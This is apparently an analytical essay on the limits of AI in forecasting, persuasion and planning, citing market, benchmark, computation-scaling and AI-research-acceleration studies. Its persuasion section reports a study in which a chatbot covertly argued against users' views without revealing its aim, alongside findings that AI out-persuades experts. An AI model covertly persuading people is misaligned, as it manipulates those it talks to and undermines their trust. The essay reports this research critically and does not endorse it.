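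Scott Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If AI stalls at about the level of the best people, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human abilities. If it keeps improving at its recent rate, it should be well ahead of them by mid-2027. Alexander expected a decisive answer within two years.

There is already some evidence that human traders on prediction markets fall short of the limit. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system on actively traded markets about politics, economics and technology. The market had a Brier score of 0.111, and the system did worse, at 0.126. But a weighted average of their forecasts, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the market's lacked, so the market can't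 have been at the limit. The improvement was only about 4%, though the best possible forecaster might improve on the market by much more.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tried to estimate how much better forecasting could get, using a rough scale based on Metaculus results. Always saying 50% scores −20, the best AI forecasting systems score about 30, professional superforecasters score about 35, and perfect foresight scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50.

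Alexander then made three guesses, or "anchors", about how far the best possible AI would exceed the best people. The last column of the table shows the average probability that such an AI would assign to events that a prediction market puts at 50% and that do happen.

| The best possible AI exceeds the best people by as much as... | Highest score | Probability given to events that happen |
|---|---|---|
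| Prediction markets exceeded simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety exceeds professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs exceed the best human players | 85 | 62% |

For the third anchor, Alexander estimated that the best chess players are about three pawns short of perfect play, about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The equivalent step in forecasting is three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

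The last two anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. If the score is 50, the team is 15 points ahead of the professionals, and adding that gap again gives 65. If it is 40, the gap is five points, and the same calculation gives 45. Adding three times the gap gives 95 and 55 respectively, compared with Alexander's 85. Alexander describes the figures as approximate and some as guesses.

A gain of 4 to 12 percentage points is larger than it sounds, because 54% is an average. An AI could reach it by forecasting 64% on half of these evenly balanced questions and 36% on the other half, if those odds were right each time. Its Brier score on them would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. If it could always buy at the market price, it would make an average profit of $28 per $100 bet. At the top of Alexander's range, its forecasts would typically be about 75% or 25%, and its Brier score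 would be 0.19.

### The case that little room remains

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In 2010, Goel, Reeves and co-authors compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. According to Scott Alexander, the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the simple models' for sports and 6% smaller for films. Reeves concludes in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather, and that a very simple rule predicts most of what can be predicted.

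Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. Even important information therefore looks unimportant when judged by how much it improves predictions. Knowing the teams' past results, as well as which side was at home, improved the predictions only about twice as much as switching from the simple model to a market did.

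Goel, Reeves and co-authors had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at football games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, where the result should be easier to predict. The typical error was still 13.0 points for one market and 13.5 for the simple model.

But geopolitics seems to be more predictable than football. Alexander estimates that skilled forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score in sports and by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics.

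Newer results suggest that the room for improvement varies a lot between subjects. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system, AuditForecast, on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. On Polymarket's sports questions, the system scored 0.252 and the market 0.254, both about the same as always saying 50%. On share-price questions, the system scored 0.095 and the market 0.127, a reduction of about a quarter. Reeves may therefore be right about sport but not about every other subject. However, the system was compared with market prices, not with a trained team's forecasts, and share-price questions suit a machine that can quickly fit a statistical model.

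The 2010 study is also limited as evidence about a ceiling. It shows that the markets of the time added little to simple models, but a better forecaster might have found patterns that both missed.

Reeves disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a ceiling in forecasting would mean. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things but thinks forecasting is an exception, so a ceiling there would be weak evidence about AI in general. Reeves compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck that no machine can play better than a child.

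### What extra computation buys a forecaster

Even if forecasts can still improve, longer thinking may not improve them. Some studies have varied how much computation a forecasting system uses.

Alur and colleagues had their system make many independent forecasts of the same event and averaged them. Accuracy improved sharply from one forecast to five and only modestly from five to 15. The mathematics of averaging explains why. If k independent forecasts vary randomly around the same typical answer, the average Brier score is

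a + b/k

where b comes from the random variation and a from everything else, including irreducible error and any mistake the forecasts share. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. That makes b about 0.0047 and a about 0.1135, so even a million forecasts would improve on ten by only about 0.0005.

A simple correction helped more than the nine extra forecasts. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the researchers used a fixed formula to move each average further away, turning 70% into about 81%. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 and needed almost no computation. Asking a language model to pick the best of ten forecasts was hardly better than using one at random because the model, like other noisy evaluators, couldn't reliably recognise the best one.

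*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and had AI agents predict 330 events, naming the possible outcomes themselves. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort through the lower settings to "high" made it more accurate, but the next setting, "xhigh", brought no further gain.

New information made a large difference in the same experiment. GPT-5.5 finished with 24.8% of its top answers right when it received fresh news each day, and 17.9% when it did not. In another test, the agent forecast each event the day before the result. It was right 31.2% of the time when it could search as often as it liked, about twice as often as when it received the results of only one search. Some of this gain came from computation, since the agent had to think about what to look for next, but the computation helped because it led the agent to more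 evidence.

Better-organised thinking can also replace some of the extra thinking. AuditForecast first chooses a statistical model, looks up the figures the model needs and calculates a starting probability. It then multiplies the odds by a number for each important fact the model leaves out. For example, a starting probability of 40% gives odds of 0.67 to 1. Multiplying these by 1.5 for one fact and by 0.8 for another gives odds of 0.8 to 1, or 44%.

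Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary search-and-reason agent on 90 questions, using the same language model at low, medium and high reasoning effort. AuditForecast was more accurate at all three settings. The ordinary agent became much less accurate at low effort, while AuditForecast's accuracy changed comparatively little. In a smaller test on 37 events, choosing the statistical model before searching for data cut the average number of searches from 23.9 to 11.7 and made the starting probabilities more accurate.

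These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Forecasters gain from some extra computation, but none of these experiments found the long, steady improvement that chess programs show. However, the experiments held the underlying language model fixed, and newer models have forecast much better than older ones. Alexander puts the recent improvement at about 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. If that continues, AI could still become much better than people at forecasting without spending longer on each question.

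AI forecasts are also cheap. Alexander used one system to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It put the probability at 7%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. Even if AI forecasts were no more accurate than a human team's, a government could get thousands of them for the price of one study by such a team.

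### Persuasion

The second prediction is harder to test, and the main recent experiments measure something slightly different. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But someone who gives to a good cause may be acting on their own values, so a donation isn't necessarily against their self-interest.

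*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied covert influence on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot. The study measured opinions rather than actions, and it compared two ways of using AI rather than AI with trained people.

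The donation result counts against the general claim that people are already near the limit of persuasion. It does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim about persuading people to act against their own interests, which matters most for fraud and manipulation. A more direct test could offer participants a choice between $10 and $5, and pay a persuader only when they choose the $5. Researchers could then compare AI with experienced salespeople, and give the AI different amounts of time to think. Even this test would involve only small sums, and people may be much harder to persuade when they could lose their savings.

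### From predicting events to choosing actions

When a forecaster gets a question, someone has already decided what to ask, listed the possible answers or set a rule for judging them, and fixed a date when the result will be known. A planner has to do most of this itself, and its actions change what happens. Goel and colleagues deliberately left such actions out of their experiment. Real news shows what followed from the decisions people made, but not what would have followed from different ones.

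This makes it hard to turn good forecasts into good advice. Suppose a company asks a prediction market how likely its profits are to rise if it replaces its chief executive. Companies often do this when they are in trouble, so the market may give a low probability even if the change would help. Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster directly what effect the change would have. But nobody can check the answer afterwards, because they can't see what would have happened had the company chosen differently. An AI with an excellent record on elections might be poor at such questions without anyone noticing.

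As with chaotic systems, a planner can sometimes do well without better predictions. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain can still dig a reservoir. Alexander thinks better forecasters would also be better at designing policies and noticing dangers nobody had asked about. That is plausible, but the forecasting contests don't measure either skill.

Alexander also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The answers were unwelcome because Alexander's own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty. Even if 1% is exactly right, whether the campaign is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty, what the treaty would be worth, and what else the movement could do with the money.

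## Measured returns to computation outside games

Weather forecasters and oil companies have worked on much the same problems for decades with faster and faster computers, so researchers can compare their results with the computing power they used. They can't do this for a treaty campaign, because nobody can rerun one with ten times as much thinking. Thompson and colleagues compared results with computing power for temperature forecasts, protein structures and oil drilling, using the same method as for chess and Go.

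### Five domains with the same curve

In each domain, the researchers fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The number b is the gain that goes with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Domain | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
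| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's drilling success | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

The US weather agency, NOAA, cut its average error in forecasting daily high and low temperatures three days ahead from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours. Halving the boxes in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computation, so a computer ten times as fast can handle boxes a little less than half as wide. The boxes in the leading European model shrank from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times the computation.

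Each tenfold increase in computation brought about the same gain at every forecast range from three days to seven, between 0.30 and 0.36°F. Chaos must eventually reduce this gain, but it had not visibly done so at seven days.

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and the protein score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the one that experimenters found. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on entries to a regular prediction contest, but could work out the computation for only five systems. One of the five was the first version of AlphaFold, which they assumed used four times as much computation as another program.

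To look for oil, companies send shock waves into the ground, record the echoes and use computers to reconstruct the layers of rock. About 70% of wells succeed with a three-dimensional reconstruction, compared with 30% to 35% without one. Thompson and colleagues studied BP's exploratory offshore wells. They had planned to include three other companies, but two had too few data points, and the third's reported success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

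### What the straight lines can't show

Because the data are historical, gains from other improvements made at the same time can be wrongly attributed to computing power. Forecasters, for instance, got better satellites and better equations as well as faster computers. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields test the effect of computing power directly. NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to find out what a computer twice as fast would achieve. Thompson and colleagues also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help.

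These are good reasons to believe that computation improves the results. They don't show that it produced the whole of each measured gain.

The drilling estimate is the most fragile. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which should have added about 10 percentage points a year to its success rate. But Thompson and colleagues also estimate that, for a given amount of computing power, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. Over 21 years, each effect would add up to more than 200 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Computing power and the difficulty of finding oil rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. If the growing difficulty lowered the success rate by only 7 points a year, the gain from computing would also have to be much smaller to fit the same data.

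The shape of the curves is also less certain than the table suggests. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, which economists usually assume. In a power law, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies performance by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The straight line accounts for more of the variation in chess (88% against 80%), but the power law accounts for more in Go (63% against 49%), and the two are almost equal for proteins. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the power-law calculation uses the logarithm of performance. On either curve, a small improvement takes a large increase in computation.

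Neither curve can continue indefinitely in every domain. If each tenfold increase in computation kept cutting the error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts by 0.33°F, nine more increases would eliminate it, which is impossible because measurements of today's weather are imperfect. Scores for protein structure prediction can't exceed 100, and AlphaFold 2 had already reached about 92.

We also can't rank the domains by their gains, because there is no way to convert Elo points into degrees. The value of a gain depends on what people do with it. An average offshore well costs $650 million, so if computation prevents one dry well in every hundred, it saves about $6.5 million per well drilled. Another hundred Elo points may be worth nothing to a chess player whose phone already runs a program that can beat any human.

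These practical problems also share some of the conditions that make search work in games. The laws of physics stay fixed, and people can eventually measure whether the answer was right. But the simulators are imperfect, and testing a drilling site is very expensive. Forecasters and protein researchers only have to make predictions, while an oil company has to choose where to drill, usually from a limited number of sites. These problems are not much like deciding what business the oil company should be in.

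### When a learned model leaves the line

Learned models have since reduced the computation a weather forecast needs. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. The leading physics-based system needed hours on a supercomputer and was less accurate on about 90% of the measures tested. On a plot of accuracy against the computation used for each forecast, GraphCast would be far above the old line.

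Much of the computation had moved into training. GraphCast learned from decades of past weather that meteorologists had reconstructed with a physics-based model, so it also benefited from the computation used in that reconstruction. Training similarly removed much of MuZero's need to search during play.

AlphaFold also depended on laboratory work, because its training data included protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment. Without such data, even a much faster computer could not have trained it. AlphaFold's jump in accuracy therefore reflects new methods and decades of experiments as well as more computation, although Thompson and colleagues attribute it to computing power when they fit a line through five systems.

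### Longer tasks and better models

An AI agent may have to take hundreds of steps to finish a piece of work, whereas forecasting a temperature takes one answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks on which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself needs.

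*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is extremely fast progress, but it doesn't measure the returns to search. Newer models have had different training and may think for longer on each task. Suppose last year's model solves 30% of a set of tasks with a budget of $10 per task and 36% with $100, while this year's model solves 50% and 56%. The newer model adds 20 percentage points and the larger budget adds six. Someone who compared only last year's $10 result with this year's $100 result would see a gain of 26 points and couldn't tell how much came from the extra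 spending.

As with Elo, the scale affects how the progress looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

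The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

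### Tasks with and without an easy check

Software tasks with automatic tests are a favourable setting for search. An agent can run its program rather than rely on an imperfect simulator, and it can usually undo a mistake and try again. Success is easy to check, and the rules rarely change during the task. However, the number of possible actions is enormous, because the agent can write any program.

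METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. For example, a program can pass its tests but be too badly organised to maintain.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on these kinds of tasks too, so the results don't show a fixed limit.

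FrontierScience, an older benchmark, showed a similar gap between tasks. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on its science-olympiad-style problems and 25% on its open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. Some of that gap may exist simply because the research tasks were harder.

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of extra time by comparing AI agents and human experts on the same seven machine-learning research tasks under different time limits. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, which both sides could divide among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

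In 2024, people gained more than AI agents from extra time, even though the tasks had automatic scores. People may have learned more from failed experiments, while the agents kept trying variations of the same idea. Kinniment and colleagues found that newer models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This result shows how much the models have improved, but not whether they now gain as much as people do from another 24 hours.

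The gains from extra attempts also levelled off in Lyu and colleagues' newer experiments on inventing machine-learning methods. Gains can level off because the agent stops generating good ideas, even when better solutions exist.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a language model can keep making sensible decisions for months while running a simulated vending machine. The model orders products from suppliers by email and instructs a second AI agent to do simulated physical jobs such as restocking.

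The same model could do very well in one run and fail completely in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business competently in its best run, but its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. In that run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and told the other agent to load the missing products. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and complained about the fees it continued to pay.

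More search from the same mistaken starting point might have produced a more elaborate plan for loading the missing products, but a quick check of the stock would have been more useful. An agent with a 2% chance each day of making an unrecoverable mistake would have about a 16% chance of getting through 90 days. If it used extra computation to check its work and caught nine out of ten of these mistakes in time, its chance would rise to about 84%. Returns to computation could therefore be high in a long task even if looking further ahead adds little.

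*AutoVend* (2026) tests newer agents on a network of vending machines. Products in a shared warehouse can't be sold until they are moved to a machine, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench add other complications, including results that arrive after different delays and payments that take time to settle.

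Much of the work in a vending business is repetitive, so a simple program with fixed rules that reliably restocks can beat an agent that writes sensible emails but sometimes loses track of its deliveries. Comparing five agents doesn't show how much any one of them would gain from ten times the computation.

These simulations keep the rules fixed and end with a clear measure of success, such as the amount of money earned. They differ from chess mainly in that the agent can't place an order, see whether customers buy the product and then go back to the previous day. They are also simpler than a real business, whose owner could sell the machines and open a café, or find that the landlord had installed a rival machine.

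### Diagnosing a patient

Diagnosis is a shorter planning problem. A doctor starts with a few symptoms and has to decide which questions and tests are worth the time and money. Each result affects what the doctor should ask next.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, an AI system, works through cases in this way. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of New England Journal of Medicine cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors. It also spent less than the doctors to reach the right answer. The test used 304 interactive cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

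The doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues, so the test probably exaggerated the system's lead over doctors in an ordinary hospital.

The result still suggests that an AI can be good at choosing questions and combining the answers, even when it starts with an incomplete description of the situation. But the study compares a whole system with doctors, so the system's lead could come from medical knowledge, better-organised reasoning or the amount of computation it uses. Researchers could separate the effect of computation from the other two by letting the same model use different amounts of it, with the same limit on the number of tests.

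The simulated cases also share two helpful features with games. Researchers can check the system's diagnosis against an accepted one, and the illness stays the same while the system investigates. A real patient may get worse while waiting for a test, give a misleading answer or refuse a procedure. A correct diagnosis also doesn't settle some questions about treatment, such as whether an operation is worth the risk.

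### Research inside AI companies

AI companies now use agents for real research, where tasks are less tidy than in a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

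Several differences between the two kinds of work could explain this. Someone monitoring a training run often looks for known warning signs and has a few standard responses. Code that serves models has to work with a large existing system and stay fast under heavy use, so a mistake may not appear in a simple test. Researchers might also hand over only the easier monitoring jobs.

The improvement since March is mostly evidence about newer models and better ways of using them. It may understate their progress, because researchers give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's staff gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026.

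OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. Like NOAA's purchases of supercomputers, these figures suggest that the buyers expect computation to help. They don't show how much the last thousand dollars' worth helped, and a company that runs its own models may pay far less than the list price.

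In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these internal records undermine forecasts that rely on benchmarks. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about nine.

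The gap is hard to dismiss, but some of it may come from the comparison itself. Naam didn't use direct METR measurements for all these models. The time horizons are estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the companies' records may be impossible. If 10% of them are, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it has to complete all of the rest, so even a nearly perfect agent would fall short.

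Even so, real tasks are probably harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. An employee may know why an earlier experiment failed, or which colleague to ask, without having written it down. More computation won't give an agent that information unless the agent can also look it up.

### Whether the gains speed up research itself

Completing more tasks helps a company only if it leads to better results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably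 explained most of the increase, and saw no strong diminishing returns so far.

If just over half of the increase came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This bears on the dispute between Felten and Good about whether better machines would rapidly design still better ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three steps. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more effective research, and that research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first step has turned out much stronger than expected. The second step could still weaken, because experiments need computing power as well as good ideas.

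Suppose a team has 100 ideas a month and enough computers to test 50. If an AI gives it 200 equally good ideas, the team can still test only 50. The team gains something if the AI can also pick the better ones. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace without a severe shortage of computing power rules out the strongest forms of this objection, but doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later.

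Narayanan doubts that handing tasks to AI leads so directly to faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release new versions only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Individual scientists have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has slowed down. Narayanan fears that AI could worsen this slowdown if everyone uses similar models and so pursues similar ideas. METR's estimate is evidence against his doubts for AI research at one company, although it measures progress by what the models can do rather than by how much users benefit.

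The companies' records contain much less evidence about the most open-ended part of research. OpenAI's data cover research from choosing a direction to reporting the results, but Help Net Security reports that agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. A team may need a year to learn whether it should have worked on a different problem, while it can learn within a day whether an agent has fixed a program.
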